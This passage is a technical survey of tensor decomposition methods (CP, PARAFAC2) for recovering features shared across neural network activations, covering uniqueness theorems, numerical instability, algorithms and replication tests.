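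The usual benchmarks can't detect this gap because they depend on distances and angles between inputs. Achara and colleagues used ten multilingual text encoders to cluster short user requests by intent. The score for agreement with the true intents was 0.198 both before and after Procrustes alignment, as expected, since a rotation doesn't change the distances between points.

These studies are more useful as tests of whether models share Z at all. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) aligned 21 image classifiers, then took one model's activations for each of 5,000 new images and found the nearest match among another model's activations. The match was the same image 64 to 87% of the time, against 0.02% by chance. However, the average correlation between models along a single coordinate was only 0.35 to 0.53, and 0.48 to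 0.58 for language models. If each coordinate is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part, the correlation equals the common share of the variance. On that assumption, these models share roughly half or somewhat less of the variance along a typical coordinate.

Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, ask whether image models for pathology are different coordinate systems for one representation. One of their measures, linear CKA, compares the similarity matrices S_k and equals 1 if two models differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. It averaged 0.69 for six models of whole slides and about 0.5 for models of small image patches, so the models differ in other ways too. This need not count against PARAFAC2, which relies on features having different weights in different models, because such differences can also lower CKA. But CKA can't distinguish a change in weights from a change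 in the features themselves.

Gabriel and colleagues tested rotation more directly. They aligned their five language models on short texts, then measured how often a new text's representation in one model landed nearest to the same text's representation in another. At the final layer, Procrustes alignment succeeded 91 to 93% of the time, compared with 82 to 85% for unrestricted linear maps between pairs of models. In the middle layers, Procrustes succeeded only 26 to 40% of the time, compared with 56 to 67% for the linear maps. If the middle layers of different models aren't rotations of each other, PARAFAC2 may fail there too, unless changes in feature weights explain the gap. Procrustes may instead have done poorly because two components held 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers, so aligning anything else would barely reduce the squared error it minimises.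 The study was also small, with 200 texts in each of its two sets.

One approach is to align the models with Procrustes and then apply CP. If feature strengths are uncorrelated across inputs, and the models differ only by rotations and positive weights, Procrustes finds the correct rotations and CP can then recover the features. If strengths are correlated, differences in the weights can make the estimated rotations wrong. PARAFAC2 avoids this by estimating the rotations and the features together. Its usual algorithm alternates between rotating each slice and fitting CP to the rotated data.

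### A third mode from the prompts

All the methods so far get the third mode from the models, but a factorial prompt design gets it from the inputs. The experimenter chooses a set of templates, such as "The capital of …" and "The best-known dish of …", and a set of entities, such as France and Japan, then runs every combination through a network and records the activations at one position, such as the last token of the prompt. In most language models, a token receives information only from earlier ones, so the position must come after both the template's wording and the entity.

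The result is a true three-way array for each network, with templates, entities and neurons as its modes. Several networks can then share one long neuron axis:

Y_ijm = Σ_r A_ir B_jr W_mr

where m runs over all the neurons of all the models, A holds the response of each feature to each template, and B holds its response to each entity. No neuron has to match any other, because each one is just another entry along the axis. We still join the neurons as before, but A and B now fix T. A shared feature is a component whose part of W is non-zero in every model.

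The earlier limits apply here, with templates and entities as the two shorter modes. For 100 templates and 200 entities, Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness for up to 298 features, while almost all arrays with up to 19,701 features have a unique decomposition. The second limit applies only if there are at least as many neurons as features, and five models of 4,096 neurons have 20,480 in total. Both limits are calculated from the theorems, and they count each model's private features as well as the shared ones. Features can be in superposition within each model.

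This approach requires features to be separable, meaning that a feature's strength on a prompt must be its response to the template multiplied by its response to the entity. For example, a feature for geography might be three times as strong after "The capital of" as after "The best-known dish of", but this ratio would have to be the same for France and Japan. A feature that is active for only one combination of template and entity also meets the requirement. A feature that is active only for France with the first template and Japan with the second does not, which is the same problem as object variation.

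Several studies have looked at activations in designs like this, and they mostly found sums rather than products. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 language models short descriptions such as a family tree, then asked about relationships that the text only implied. They propose that the activations for a name in a given role are approximately

a(name, role) ≈ φ(name) + ψ(role).

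If so, moving a name to a different role should add the same vector regardless of the name. They estimated this vector from other prompts, then added it to the activations for one person in a family tree and subtracted it from those for another. As predicted, the models' answers were consistent with the two people having swapped roles.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Llama 3 8B. When a text introduces several entities with several attributes each, the activations form a grid, with the order of the entities along one axis and the order of the relations along the other. Each point in a regular grid is also a sum of two parts, here one for the entity's position and one for the relation's. But the axes were chosen to predict those two orders, so the method could easily miss other structure.

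If the factorial design gives a purely additive array, every feature that depends on the name has the same strength in all roles, so the columns of these features in A are all constant and CP cannot separate them. The same is true of the features that depend on the role, whose columns in B are constant. By this argument, the stack separates the space of names from the space of roles, apart from a constant offset, but leaves T free within each. It would identify an individual feature only if no other feature depended on the same factor, name or role.

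The same may apply to images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about training, simple linear classifiers can reliably recognise new combinations of concepts only if the model's activations are a sum of one part per concept. The paper also found that this held partially in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and more closely in models that handled new combinations better. A factorial stack would therefore reveal least about the models that generalise best to new combinations.

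The activations could still contain products of name and role terms. The additive formula is an approximation, and a test based on answers can succeed even if there is a smaller interaction between name and role. Subtracting the average over templates and the average over entities from the activations, then adding back the overall average, removes the additive part and leaves the interaction. Templates that ask about different attributes of an entity seem more likely to produce an interaction than templates that only change its role. A researcher could check this on one network before stacking several.

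### Linking a new model to an identified stack

Harshman and Lundy describe another option, in which several arrays share one mode. In particular, an ordinary matrix can share a mode with a three-way array. Suppose the checkpoints of network A form a stack that determines Z. Then run network B, whose neurons don't match, on the same inputs to get a matrix X_B. Because Z is now known, ordinary regression gives B's directions:

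D_B = X_BᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹.

This works for any number of neurons in B, provided that the columns of Z are linearly independent. But it assumes that B's features have the same strengths as A's on every input. It can't find features that only B has, and any features that couldn't be separated using the checkpoints of A remain mixed in the results for B.

Johannessen and colleagues show both the benefit and the risk of linking datasets. They linked real measurements of 161 blood substances to cleaner simulated data on six of them. The simulated data contained a clear insulin and glucose component, which the real data alone showed only weakly or not at all. After linking, the component appeared in the real data and correlated more strongly with measures such as body mass index. These correlations are an important outside check because, as the researchers note about one of their models, the link forced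 the simulated pattern into the model of the real data. Linking two networks could likewise make a feature of A appear in B.

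## Noise, nearly proportional features and the cost of computation

The uniqueness theorems assume that R features reproduce a stack exactly. This never happens with real activations, because small errors in the entries of a large stack almost always raise its rank, so the theorems do not apply. We need to know whether every set of R features that fits well is close to the right one, and whether a computer can find such a set in a reasonable time.

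### How a small error moves the features

In the earlier two-feature example, the first feature was twice as strong in model 2 and the second was half as strong. Keep the same features, with strengths (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the two inputs, but let the ratios be 2 and 2.01. The first model's activations are still X₁ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], and the second model's are now X₂ = [[2, 4.01], [0, 2.01]]. The eigenvectors of X₂X₁⁻¹ still give the correct strengths, but errors of 0.01 or less in X₂ are enough to change them completely:

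| X₂ | X₂X₁⁻¹ | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [[2, 0.01], [0, 2.01]] | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| 4.01 becomes 4.00 | [[2, 0], [0, 2.01]] | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| 4.01 becomes 4.02 | [[2, 0.02], [0, 2.01]] | (1, 0) and (2, 1) |
| 2 becomes 2.01 | [[2.01, −0.01], [0, 2.01]] | (1, 0) only |
| 2 becomes 2.01 and 0 becomes 0.005 | [[2.01, −0.01], [0.005, 2]] | None, as the eigenvalues are complex |

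In the second row, an error of 0.25% produces the split that treats each input as its own feature. A monitor for the second feature would then miss it on input 1. With ratios of 2 and 0.5, the same error would only change that feature's strengths from (1, 1) to about (1.007, 1). As a rule of thumb, an eigenvector moves by the size of the error divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, which is 0.01 in the second row and 1.5 with ratios of 2 and 0.5.

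Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable*, measure this sensitivity by the condition number of a CP decomposition. Treat each component as an array of its own, with entries Z_ir D_jr C_kr, and measure the size of an array by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then change the stack very slightly, to another stack of rank R. The condition number is

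κ = the largest possible value of (change in the components) / (change in the stack),

in the limit of very small changes. In the second row of the table, an error of 0.01 changes the two components by 3.17 in total, so κ is at least 317. With ratios of 2 and 0.5, the same error changes the components by only 1.7 times its own size.

According to *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019), κ limits how precise any method can be. Getting more precise results from a badly conditioned stack therefore requires different data or further assumptions rather than a better algorithm.

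Weak features may be recovered inaccurately even when κ is small. *A Riemannian Trust Region Method for the Canonical Tensor Rank Approximation Problem* (2017) points out that κ measures changes in the components relative to the whole stack, so a component much smaller than the stack can still be badly wrong. For example, if κ is 10 and the error is 0.1% of the size of the stack, the components can change by 1% of that size. This is only a 2% change for a component half as large as the stack, but it could completely alter one that is 1% as large.

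With only two models, nearly equal ratios are hard to avoid. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and all their weight vectors lie in one plane, so some pair is likely to be almost proportional. Beltrán and colleagues proved that if the weights are random and R is large, κ exceeds 4R² with probability at least about 5%, whatever the strengths and directions are. For a thousand features, 4R² is four million. Adding models gives the weight vectors more dimensions, which makes nearly proportional pairs less likely. The general version of the bound scales as R^(2/(K−1)), which for a thousand features is a million with two models, 32 with five and 4 with eleven. Because this is a lower bound on κ, it shows that this source of error shrinks quickly as models are added, but not that eleven models are enough.

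### Kruskal's theorem with errors

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2014), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, proved a version of Kruskal's theorem that allows for error. Ordinary k-rank counts columns as independent even when they are nearly dependent. They replaced it with a robust k-rank, the largest k such that every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ, for a chosen τ. The smallest singular value is the length of the shortest vector we can make from the columns using coefficients whose squares add up to 1, and it is zero if the columns are dependent.

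In both versions of the two-feature example, the weights have k-rank 2. With ratios of 2 and 0.5, their smallest singular value is 0.62, so their robust k-rank is also 2 for any τ above about 1.6. With ratios of 2 and 2.01, the smallest singular value is 0.0032, so τ has to be at least about 317 for the robust k-rank to be 2.

The theorem applies if the columns of Z, D and C have bounded lengths and the three robust k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 2. Suppose that another set of at most R features, also with bounded lengths, reproduces the stack to within ε. Then its strengths, directions and weights all match the original ones to within ε′, after reordering and rescaling, provided that

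ε ≤ ε′ / (R⁶ p),

where p is a polynomial in the dimensions of the array, the bounds on the lengths and the values of τ. The other set does not need to satisfy any independence condition.

The main achievement is a polynomial bound. Kruskal's original proof uses an induction with about k steps, and a direct adaptation would multiply the error by about τn at each step. The initial error would then have to be below 1/(τn)ᵏ, which is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when τn is 100 and k is 50. Bhaskara and colleagues found a different induction that avoids this growth in error.

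Even so, the bound is too strict to use directly on a network. For a thousand features, R⁶ is 10¹⁸, so the permitted error is smaller than the relative rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, about 10⁻¹⁶. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and recovery may work with much larger errors. The theorem shows that slight errors in the data don't suddenly make well-separated features unidentifiable, but it doesn't establish how much error a given stack can tolerate.

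Superposition makes the robust condition harder to meet. The limit of n + K − 2 features in the section on Kruskal's condition assumed that any n directions are independent. A set of 4,096 random unit directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a smallest singular value of around 1/4,096, and even the worst set in the dictionary has to meet the condition. So with a moderate τ, the robust k-rank of D is well below n, and the theorem covers fewer features.

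### Components that grow and cancel

In the fourth row of the table, X₂ = [[2.01, 4.01], [0, 2.01]] and there is only one eigenvector. No two features reproduce this stack, because they would give two independent eigenvectors. But two features can come as close to it as we like:

| Largest error in any entry | Component 1: strengths and direction | Component 2: strengths and direction |
|---|---|---|
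| 0.001 | (1, 0) and (1, 12) | (1, −0.1) and (0, −10) |
| 0.0001 | (1, 0) and (1, 102) | (1, −0.01) and (0, −100) |
| 0.00001 | (1, 0) and (1, 1002) | (1, −0.001) and (0, −1000) |

On input 1, the second neuron's activation in model 1 is 2, which the last pair of components produces as 1,002 minus 1,000. Each improvement in the fit makes the components larger and more nearly opposite, and no pair fits best.

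In *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, de Silva and Lim (2008) show that this is common. Their basic construction takes two different vectors x and y in each mode and forms

m (x₁ + y₁/m) ⊗ (x₂ + y₂/m) ⊗ (x₃ + y₃/m) − m x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ x₃,

where ⊗ multiplies vectors from different modes into a rank-one array. As m increases, both terms grow without limit, but their difference approaches an array of rank 3. They proved that every array of higher rank that two-component arrays approach in this way has rank exactly 3 and comes from this construction. For three-mode arrays of any size with at least two entries in each mode, the set with no best two-component fit has positive volume, so a randomly chosen array has some chance of being in it. In the 2 × 2 × 2 case, no array of rank 3 has a best two-component fit, which covers the last two rows of the first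 table. Using a different measure of error doesn't help. Matrices never have this problem, and neither do fits with a single component.

A program still returns an answer because it stops after a set number of steps or when the fit barely improves, so the components depend on where it stopped. Psychologists and chemists noticed such solutions in practice and called them degenerate. These solutions typically contain two very large components that are nearly proportional in every mode and have opposite signs. Removing either one makes the fit much worse, so both look important. Delisle and Tan found a similar effect in sparse autoencoders, where cancellation inflated the apparent importance of unstable features.

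A best fit always exists if a constraint keeps the components bounded. If strengths, directions and weights are all non-negative, components cannot cancel, so none of them can be larger than the fit. Making only the strengths and weights non-negative, as in semi-NMF, is not enough, because large components with nearly opposite directions can still cancel. Requiring the columns of Z to be perpendicular also works, because the components are then perpendicular to one another and their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the fit. Under superposition, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, but the columns of Z can be if there are enough inputs. However, there is usually no reason to expect real features to satisfy this constraint.

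A penalty on the size of all the entries also works, but the answer depends on the strength of the penalty. Limiting the number of active features does not work, because two are enough for cancellation. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) lists non-negativity, orthogonality and sparsity as common ways to make CP more stable.

Because of cancellation, fewer than R features might come arbitrarily close to a stack that really has R. The theorem of Bhaskara and colleagues rules this out for components of bounded size. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz proved in 2026 that it is also impossible with growing components, as long as the k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 1, one less than Kruskal's condition requires. For an exact stack that meets this condition, the error of any smaller set of features is therefore at least some positive minimum. The stack in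 the table doesn't contradict this, because it has rank 3 and its k-ranks add up to at most 6, below the required 7. The result doesn't give the size of the minimum error or guarantee that a noisy copy of the stack has a best fit with R components.

### Algorithms for up to as many features as neurons

Simultaneous diagonalisation is the eigenvector method applied to any number of models. It takes the stack and a value of R no larger than the number of neurons or inputs, and has four steps:

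1. Mix the K slices into two, often with random coefficients.
2. Find the R-dimensional spaces that the strengths and directions span, and express both slices in those coordinates.
3. Multiply one slice by the inverse of the other and compute the eigenvectors, which give the strengths.
4. Use least squares to find the directions and weights.

The eigenvalue method is fast and needs no starting guess. On noisy data, it fails when eigenvalues are nearly equal or become complex. Its first step, mixing the slices into two matrices, can cause this even when the full stack separates the features well. For example, fifty models may give a thousand features very different weights, but mixing reduces each feature's fifty weights to two, and some of the resulting pairs are nearly proportional.

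Beltrán and colleagues proved that every algorithm that reduces the stack to two slices in this way is unstable on some open set of stacks, even if each step is numerically stable. This happens because κ can be much larger for the two mixed slices than for the original stack. Their theorem covers stacks with more than R + 1 entries in every mode, so it requires more than R + 1 models, and most stacks would have fewer. For random decompositions, they found that the algorithms typically lost a few digits of precision.

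Alternating least squares uses all the slices. It starts from a chosen R and a guess, usually random, for the factors. It finds the best Z by ordinary regression with D and C fixed, then updates D and then C in the same way, each time with the other two fixed, and repeats. The error never increases, but the algorithm can settle on a poor fit, so researchers usually run it from several starting points. De Silva and Lim knew of no algorithm that was guaranteed to reach the best fit from any starting point.

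Alternating least squares can also stall for a long time. Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.99, and so do their weights. In the regression for Z, the cosine between their two predictors is the product, about 0.98, which magnifies errors in the difference between their strengths about sevenfold. The next update uses these poor estimates, so the fit may improve very slowly over thousands of rounds. If the stack has no best fit, slow progress may instead mean that two components are growing and cancelling each other. A common compromise is to start from the result of simultaneous diagonalisation.

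Different answers from different starts can also mean that the decomposition isn't unique. In *Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach*, Zhou, Iacovides and colleagues (2025) analysed three signals with frequencies of 20, 40 and 41 Hz, each in its own channel. All three were constant over time, so their profiles in the time mode were proportional. Alternating least squares returned different components in every run, and in the run they show, all three components contained the 20 Hz frequency. Running the algorithm for longer would not have helped. After they added time samples in which the profiles differed, each component contained only one frequency.

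### Algorithms for more features than neurons

Kruskal's theorem and the generic uniqueness theorems cover features in superposition, but simultaneous diagonalisation does not. Computing the rank of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard, so we can't expect an efficient method that works on every stack. Until recently, nobody had an efficient algorithm for decomposing almost all n × n × n arrays with even 1% more than n components.

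Koiran (2024), in *An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition*, gave the first such algorithm. It handles almost all n × n × K arrays with up to 4n/3 components, provided that there are at least four slices. For a stack with more inputs than neurons, we could first mix the inputs into n combinations. The algorithm multiplies each slice by the inverse of the first slice. If the number of features, R, is at most n, the resulting matrices have the same eigenvectors and therefore commute (the order in which we multiply them doesn't matter). With more than n features they generally don't commute, but they are still the top-left corners of larger R × R matrices that do. The algorithm computes the missing entries, applies simultaneous diagonalisation to the larger matrices, and cuts the results back to the original size. For 4,096 neurons and four models, this allows 5,461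 features, whereas Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness for only 4,097.

*Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) raised the limit to nearly 2n components for large n × n × n arrays. The method rearranges the array into a much larger matrix in which every component adds the same amount to the rank. In the simplest case, due to Strassen, the matrix has 3n rows and columns and each component adds 2 to its rank, so the method can handle up to 3n/2 components. Larger versions come closer to 2n but need more slices. According to Koiran, the new algorithm requires at least 18 slices, and with 18 it handles 14n/9 − 1,458 components. For 4,096 neurons this is about 4,900, fewer than Koiran's own limit.

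Almost all arrays of this shape have a unique decomposition for R up to a constant times n², which is far more components than these algorithms can handle. Kothari and colleagues proved that no rearrangement of their type can be used to count more than 2n components, and they suspect that the gap may be fundamental. Other algorithms can handle about n^1.5 components, but only if the components are random and therefore nearly perpendicular. Assuming this of trained features would be risky because some of them overlap strongly.

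The gap is much smaller when there are at least as many inputs as features. Finding the features then means finding the rank-one matrices in a known space, as in the earlier uniqueness argument. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that finds them in polynomial time for almost all stacks with up to (n − 1)(K − 1)/4 features, a quarter of the generic limit for uniqueness. For 4,096 neurons and 131,072 features, the algorithm would need 130 models, compared with 34 for uniqueness.

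A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long. A matrix has rank one if all its 2 × 2 determinants are zero, and for a mixture of R features, each determinant is a quadratic function of the R coefficients. Treating every product of two coefficients as an unknown makes these conditions linear, but 131,072 features would give 8.6 billion unknowns.

Bhargava and colleagues gave an algorithm that works for every stack satisfying Kruskal's condition. It looks for mixtures of slices with unusually low rank, which occur when several features cancel out at once, and works out the features from the pattern of these mixtures. The running time is the size of the array raised to a power proportional to k, where k is 2R + 2 minus the sum of the two largest k-ranks. With independent strengths and p more features than neurons, k is p + 2, so the method is practical only if p is very small. For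 131,072 features and 4,096 neurons, k would be 126,978. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for all such stacks, and Bhaskara and colleagues offered a $100 prize for an answer. Their own search method tolerates errors and doesn't need Kruskal's condition, but its running time is exponential in R².

| Method | Stacks it covers | Limit on features | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
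| Simultaneous diagonalisation | At least two models | n | Nearly equal ratios |
| Koiran | Almost all with n inputs and at least four models | 4n/3 | No analysis of noise |
| Kothari and colleagues | Almost all with about n inputs and many models | Nearly 2n | No analysis of noise |
| Search for rank-one matrices | Almost all with at least R inputs | (n − 1)(K − 1)/4 | Enormous systems of equations |
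| Bhargava and colleagues | All that satisfy Kruskal's condition | n + K − 2 | Time grows exponentially with R − n |

The analyses of the last four methods assume exact data. Koiran leaves the effects of limited precision to future work, as do Kothari and colleagues. Alternating least squares can be run with any R and any data, so it is the obvious choice for a large noisy stack in superposition, but it is not guaranteed to find the right features even when they are unique.

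### What counts as noise in a stack of models

A network's activations contain almost no measurement noise, because running it twice on the same input gives the same numbers apart from rounding. So the errors in a stack are mostly real structure the CP model leaves out. Adding more inputs may not average these errors out, and they may be uneven across features or models.

The error of −0.01 in the second row of the first table could come from a third feature that exists only in model 2, is active only on input 1, and lowers the activation of neuron 2 by 0.01. Leaving out this weak feature is enough to give a much stronger feature the wrong strengths.

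Omitting many weak features can cause a large error. Suppose a decomposition omits 1,000 features, each accounting for 0.01% of the sum of squared activations. If they don't overlap, together they account for 10% of the sum, so the error is 32% of the size of the stack. If κ is 10, an error this large could change the remaining components by more than the size of the whole stack. The error may well point in a less harmful direction, but we can't assume it does.

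Features present in only some models fit the CP formula, with zero weights in the other models, as long as R is large enough to include them. If R counts only the shared features, the rest become errors, which may be as strong as the shared features. Including these extra features uses up part of the limited number that the stack can identify.

Nonlinear responses don't fit the formula however large R is relative to the number of real features. In the earlier threshold example, raising the threshold changed the feature's strengths on two tokens from (3, 1) to (2, 0). The closest multiple of (3, 1) is (1.8, 0.6), which leaves 10% of the feature's squared strength in the second model unexplained. This error lies along the feature's own direction, so, as with object variation, the data would not be enough to separate the feature from an extra component that absorbed the error.

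### Too few or too many components

PCA finds its components one at a time, so the first is the same whether we compute one component or ten. Zhou and colleagues point out that CP fits its components jointly, and that going from R to R + 1 components typically changes all of them.

A good fit is poor evidence that R is large enough. In the original two-feature stack, with ratios of 2 and 0.5, the best single component has a direction proportional to (1, 1.55), strengths in the proportion 4.7 to 1, and a ratio of 1.36 between the models. It matches neither feature, yet it accounts for 96% of the sum of squared activations. With R = 2, the fit is exact and this component disappears.

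If R is too large, the extra components have no correct value. If we fit three components to the same stack, we could split the first feature's strengths, (1, 0), into (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3) and give both parts the original direction and weights. The fit is still exact, but two of the three components are wrong. When the stack contains errors, the extra component may fit some of them, or it may grow and cancel against another component.

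Tarasov and colleagues note that researchers have to choose R heuristically. The theory treats R as a fixed property of the stack, but a real network may have many progressively weaker features, with no clear point at which features end and noise begins. Different choices of R could then each give a stable but different set of features.

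## Tests that a recovered feature is unique and shared

A CP program returns R components from any stack, even one filled with random numbers, so we need separate evidence that the components are unique and that the models share them. In *How Can I Know If It's 'Real'?*, Harshman (1984) sorted the checks by how much fitting they require. Some need only the data or a single fit, others need many fits to the same data, and the most demanding compare several datasets. Starting with the checks that need the least fitting makes sense for networks too, because one fit may take a long time.

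### Random restarts

The simplest check is to fit the same stack again from different random starting points. Harshman and Lundy recommend six starts. They write that if all six agree, the probability that further starts would reveal another solution at least as likely is below 0.05. We can reproduce this bound by supposing that half of all starts lead to one solution and half to another. The probability that the last five starts all match the first is then (1/2)⁵, or about 0.031. With only five starts, it would be 0.0625, which is above 0.05.

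Six starts are too few to find rarer solutions reliably. If one start in ten reaches the best fit, six starts miss it 53% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring this below 5%. *Tensor analysis for lipid transport* (2026) used 15 starts, then matched components across all the runs by sorting them into R clusters. The clustering method always returns R clusters, so the analyst also needs to check that each one is tight.

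When runs from different starting points disagree, a run with a clearly worse fit probably stopped at a local optimum. If the runs fit equally well, the decomposition may not be unique. Harshman and Lundy suggest that such runs may also disagree because the decomposition has too few components, so each run finds a different subset of the features.

Agreement between starts shows only that the answer is unique for this particular sample. In the earlier example where both features double, X₂ = 2X₁ = [[2, 4], [0, 2]] and the stack cannot separate them. But an error of 0.01 in one entry is enough to make the answer unique:

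| Recorded X₂ | Strengths in the unique exact fit |
|---|---|
| [[2.01, 4], [0, 2]] | (1, 0) and (2, 1) |
| [[2, 4], [0, 2.01]] | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The true strengths are (1, 0) and (1, 1). In each row, every start that reaches the exact fit gives the same wrong answer, because the error alone determines that answer. Degenerate solutions, with large components that nearly cancel, can also pass this check, since Harshman and Lundy report that they recur reliably from different starting points.

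### Split halves and Tucker's congruence

A new sample would have different errors, so the next check is to split the inputs at random into two halves and fit each half separately. For text, it is better to assign whole documents to each half than individual tokens, since neighbouring tokens have much in common. The two halves contain different inputs, so we can't compare the features' strengths on those inputs, only their directions and their weights in each model.

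The usual measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two lists of numbers x and y, it is

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. If a feature has direction (3, 1, 0) in one half and (6, 2, 1) in the other, then φ = 20/√(10 × 41) = 0.99. The second direction is about twice as long, but φ ignores length.

Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020) report in *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* that proposed cut-offs range from 0.80 to 0.95, and that values below this range are generally agreed to mean the factors differ. A common convention, based on asking practitioners how similar pairs of factors looked to them, treats 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and anything above 0.95 as equality. These cut-offs are lenient for our purposes. If T rotates two perpendicular directions by 30 degrees, each still has a congruence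 of 0.87 with the original, and even a cut-off of 0.95 allows a rotation of 18 degrees.

Congruence can also be high without a meaningful match. Because all their numbers are positive, the strengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a congruence of 0.71, even though one rises where the other falls. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, used simulations to estimate how much congruence arises by chance. Chance matters much less for directions in a large network. Among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.07. But real activations are far from random, and a few dominant components can make many directions look similar.

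We also have to match components before comparing them, because their order and signs are arbitrary. Lovik and colleagues analysed 1,000 subsamples of one personality survey, and in 449 of them the five factors came out in a different order from the first subsample. Matching should be one-to-one.

A component may replicate or fail to replicate in a single split by chance, so Harshman and Lundy used two. They divided 24 people at random into four quarters, A to D, and compared A and B with C and D, then A and C with B and D. Models with one, two, three and four components explained 47%, 56%, 60% and 63% of the variation. In the two-component model, the first component replicated in both comparisons and the second in only one. The three- and four-component solutions failed both times, even though they fitted better. Harshman and Lundy accepted two components, arguing that chance could not explain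 replication in even one comparison. However, requiring replication in only one of two comparisons gives a weak component two chances to pass.

Comparing the subspaces that the components span is also useful. *Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (2024) does this for ordinary factor analysis, averaging the largest angle between the two subspaces over many random splits. T does not affect such a measure. If the subspaces agree but the individual directions don't, the analysis has found the right subspace of activation space without determining the features in it.

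### Splitting the models

Splitting the inputs leaves every model in both halves, so it can't show whether a feature depends on a few of the models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives an example from ordinary factor analysis of questionnaire answers rather than activations. Contreras gave 25 language models a questionnaire about their own behaviour 30 times each. One of the five factors, verbosity, had a congruence of 0.961 between the first 15 runs and the last 15. But when Contreras removed OpenAI's four models and repeated the analysis, its congruence with the original factor was only 0.611. Removing one developer's models usually changed the factors little, with a median congruence of 0.981 for the worst-matching factor.

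For activations, the same test divides the models into two groups, fits each group on the same inputs, and compares the strengths. If the neurons match, it can compare the directions too. The test can fail even when the features are shared. Suppose four models all contain the same two features, with weights (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 1). The full stack separates the features, and restarts that reach the best fit will agree. The last two models also separate them, but the first two can't, because both features double from the first model to the second.

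Restarts within each half, together with a comparison of subspaces, help to distinguish the possible causes:

| Restarts within each half | Subspaces of the two halves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree in at least one half | Similar | Too little variation in the weights to separate the features |
| Agree in both | Similar | Errors, or features that change which inputs activate them, have fixed the axes differently |
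| Agree in both | Different | The two groups of models represent different features |

Only the last row is direct evidence against sharing. In the middle row, the models may have the same features, but the stack has not identified them.

Halving the number of models also reduces how many features a stack can determine. Under the generic limit, 4,096 neurons and 131,072 features require at least 34 models, so a fair split-half test needs at least 68. A test that leaves out one model at a time needs only 35.

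### Choosing the number of components

Core consistency tests whether a fitted CP model has too many components. The Tucker decomposition, which lets components combine freely across modes, stores the weight of each combination in an R × R × R array G, called the core. In a CP model, component 1 combines only with component 1, and so on, so the entry g_pqr should be 1 when p = q = r and 0 otherwise. The test keeps the fitted Z, D and C, finds the core that best reproduces the data, and computes

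core consistency = 100 × (1 − Σ (g_pqr − t_pqr)² / R),

where t_pqr is the value that CP requires. With two components and a core that is perfect except for one stray entry of 0.5, the result is 100 × (1 − 0.25/2) = 87.5.

Bro and Kiers (2003) proposed using the largest R for which the model is sufficiently consistent, but warned that the theory behind the measure was incomplete. There is no fixed cut-off. The documentation for Eigenvector's *corcondia*, a program that computes the measure, treats values well below 70–90% as a warning and calls the method ad hoc. *Estimating the outcome of spreading processes on networks with incomplete information* (2017) describes values above 50 as usually acceptable, but used a stricter rule, increasing R until all five random starts scored below 85 and then going back by one. *Core consistency diagnostic in PARAFAC2* found that low values generally indicate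 too many components in PARAFAC2 as well.

Core consistency is misleading for most stacks of networks, because they have more features than models. Many cores then fit equally well, and the usual calculation returns the smallest. Even if the data are exact and the strengths and directions are linearly independent, a perfect decomposition of K models into R features scores only 100K/R, which is 3.4 for 34 models and 1,000 features. Superposition lowers the score further.

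Held-out fit doesn't have this problem. This method hides some entries of the stack, fits the rest, and increases R until the error on the hidden entries stops falling. The hidden data must be new, which is easy to get wrong. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) studied how parliamentary language changed over two centuries by training crosscoders on language-model activations, with languages or periods in place of models. Each crosscoder trained on 18,000 groups, each containing one sentence per language or period, and was tested on 2,000 more. But when the periods were decades, each had only about 293 distinct sentences, so an average sentence would appear about 61 times in training. Unless the study split the sentences into training and test sets before grouping them, the test mostly measured fit on new combinations of sentences already seen in training.

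Held-out fit also can't detect a wrong T when the data leave T free, as they do when X₂ = 2X₁.

### Planted features

A planted-feature test adds a component with known strengths, direction and weights to the data, then checks whether the method recovers it. *muxvizpy* (2026), a software library for analysing biological networks, used an entirely artificial array of four planted components. It matched the components one-to-one, adjusted their signs and scales, and compared its results with those of an established program. Such a test can find programming errors, but it doesn't show how the method performs on real activations.

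A more relevant test is to add the planted feature to the real stack, so that the method has to recover it alongside everything else in the activations. Repeating this at different strengths shows how weak a feature can be before the method fails to recover it. Giving the planted feature nearly the same weight profile as a strong existing feature tests whether the method can separate the two.

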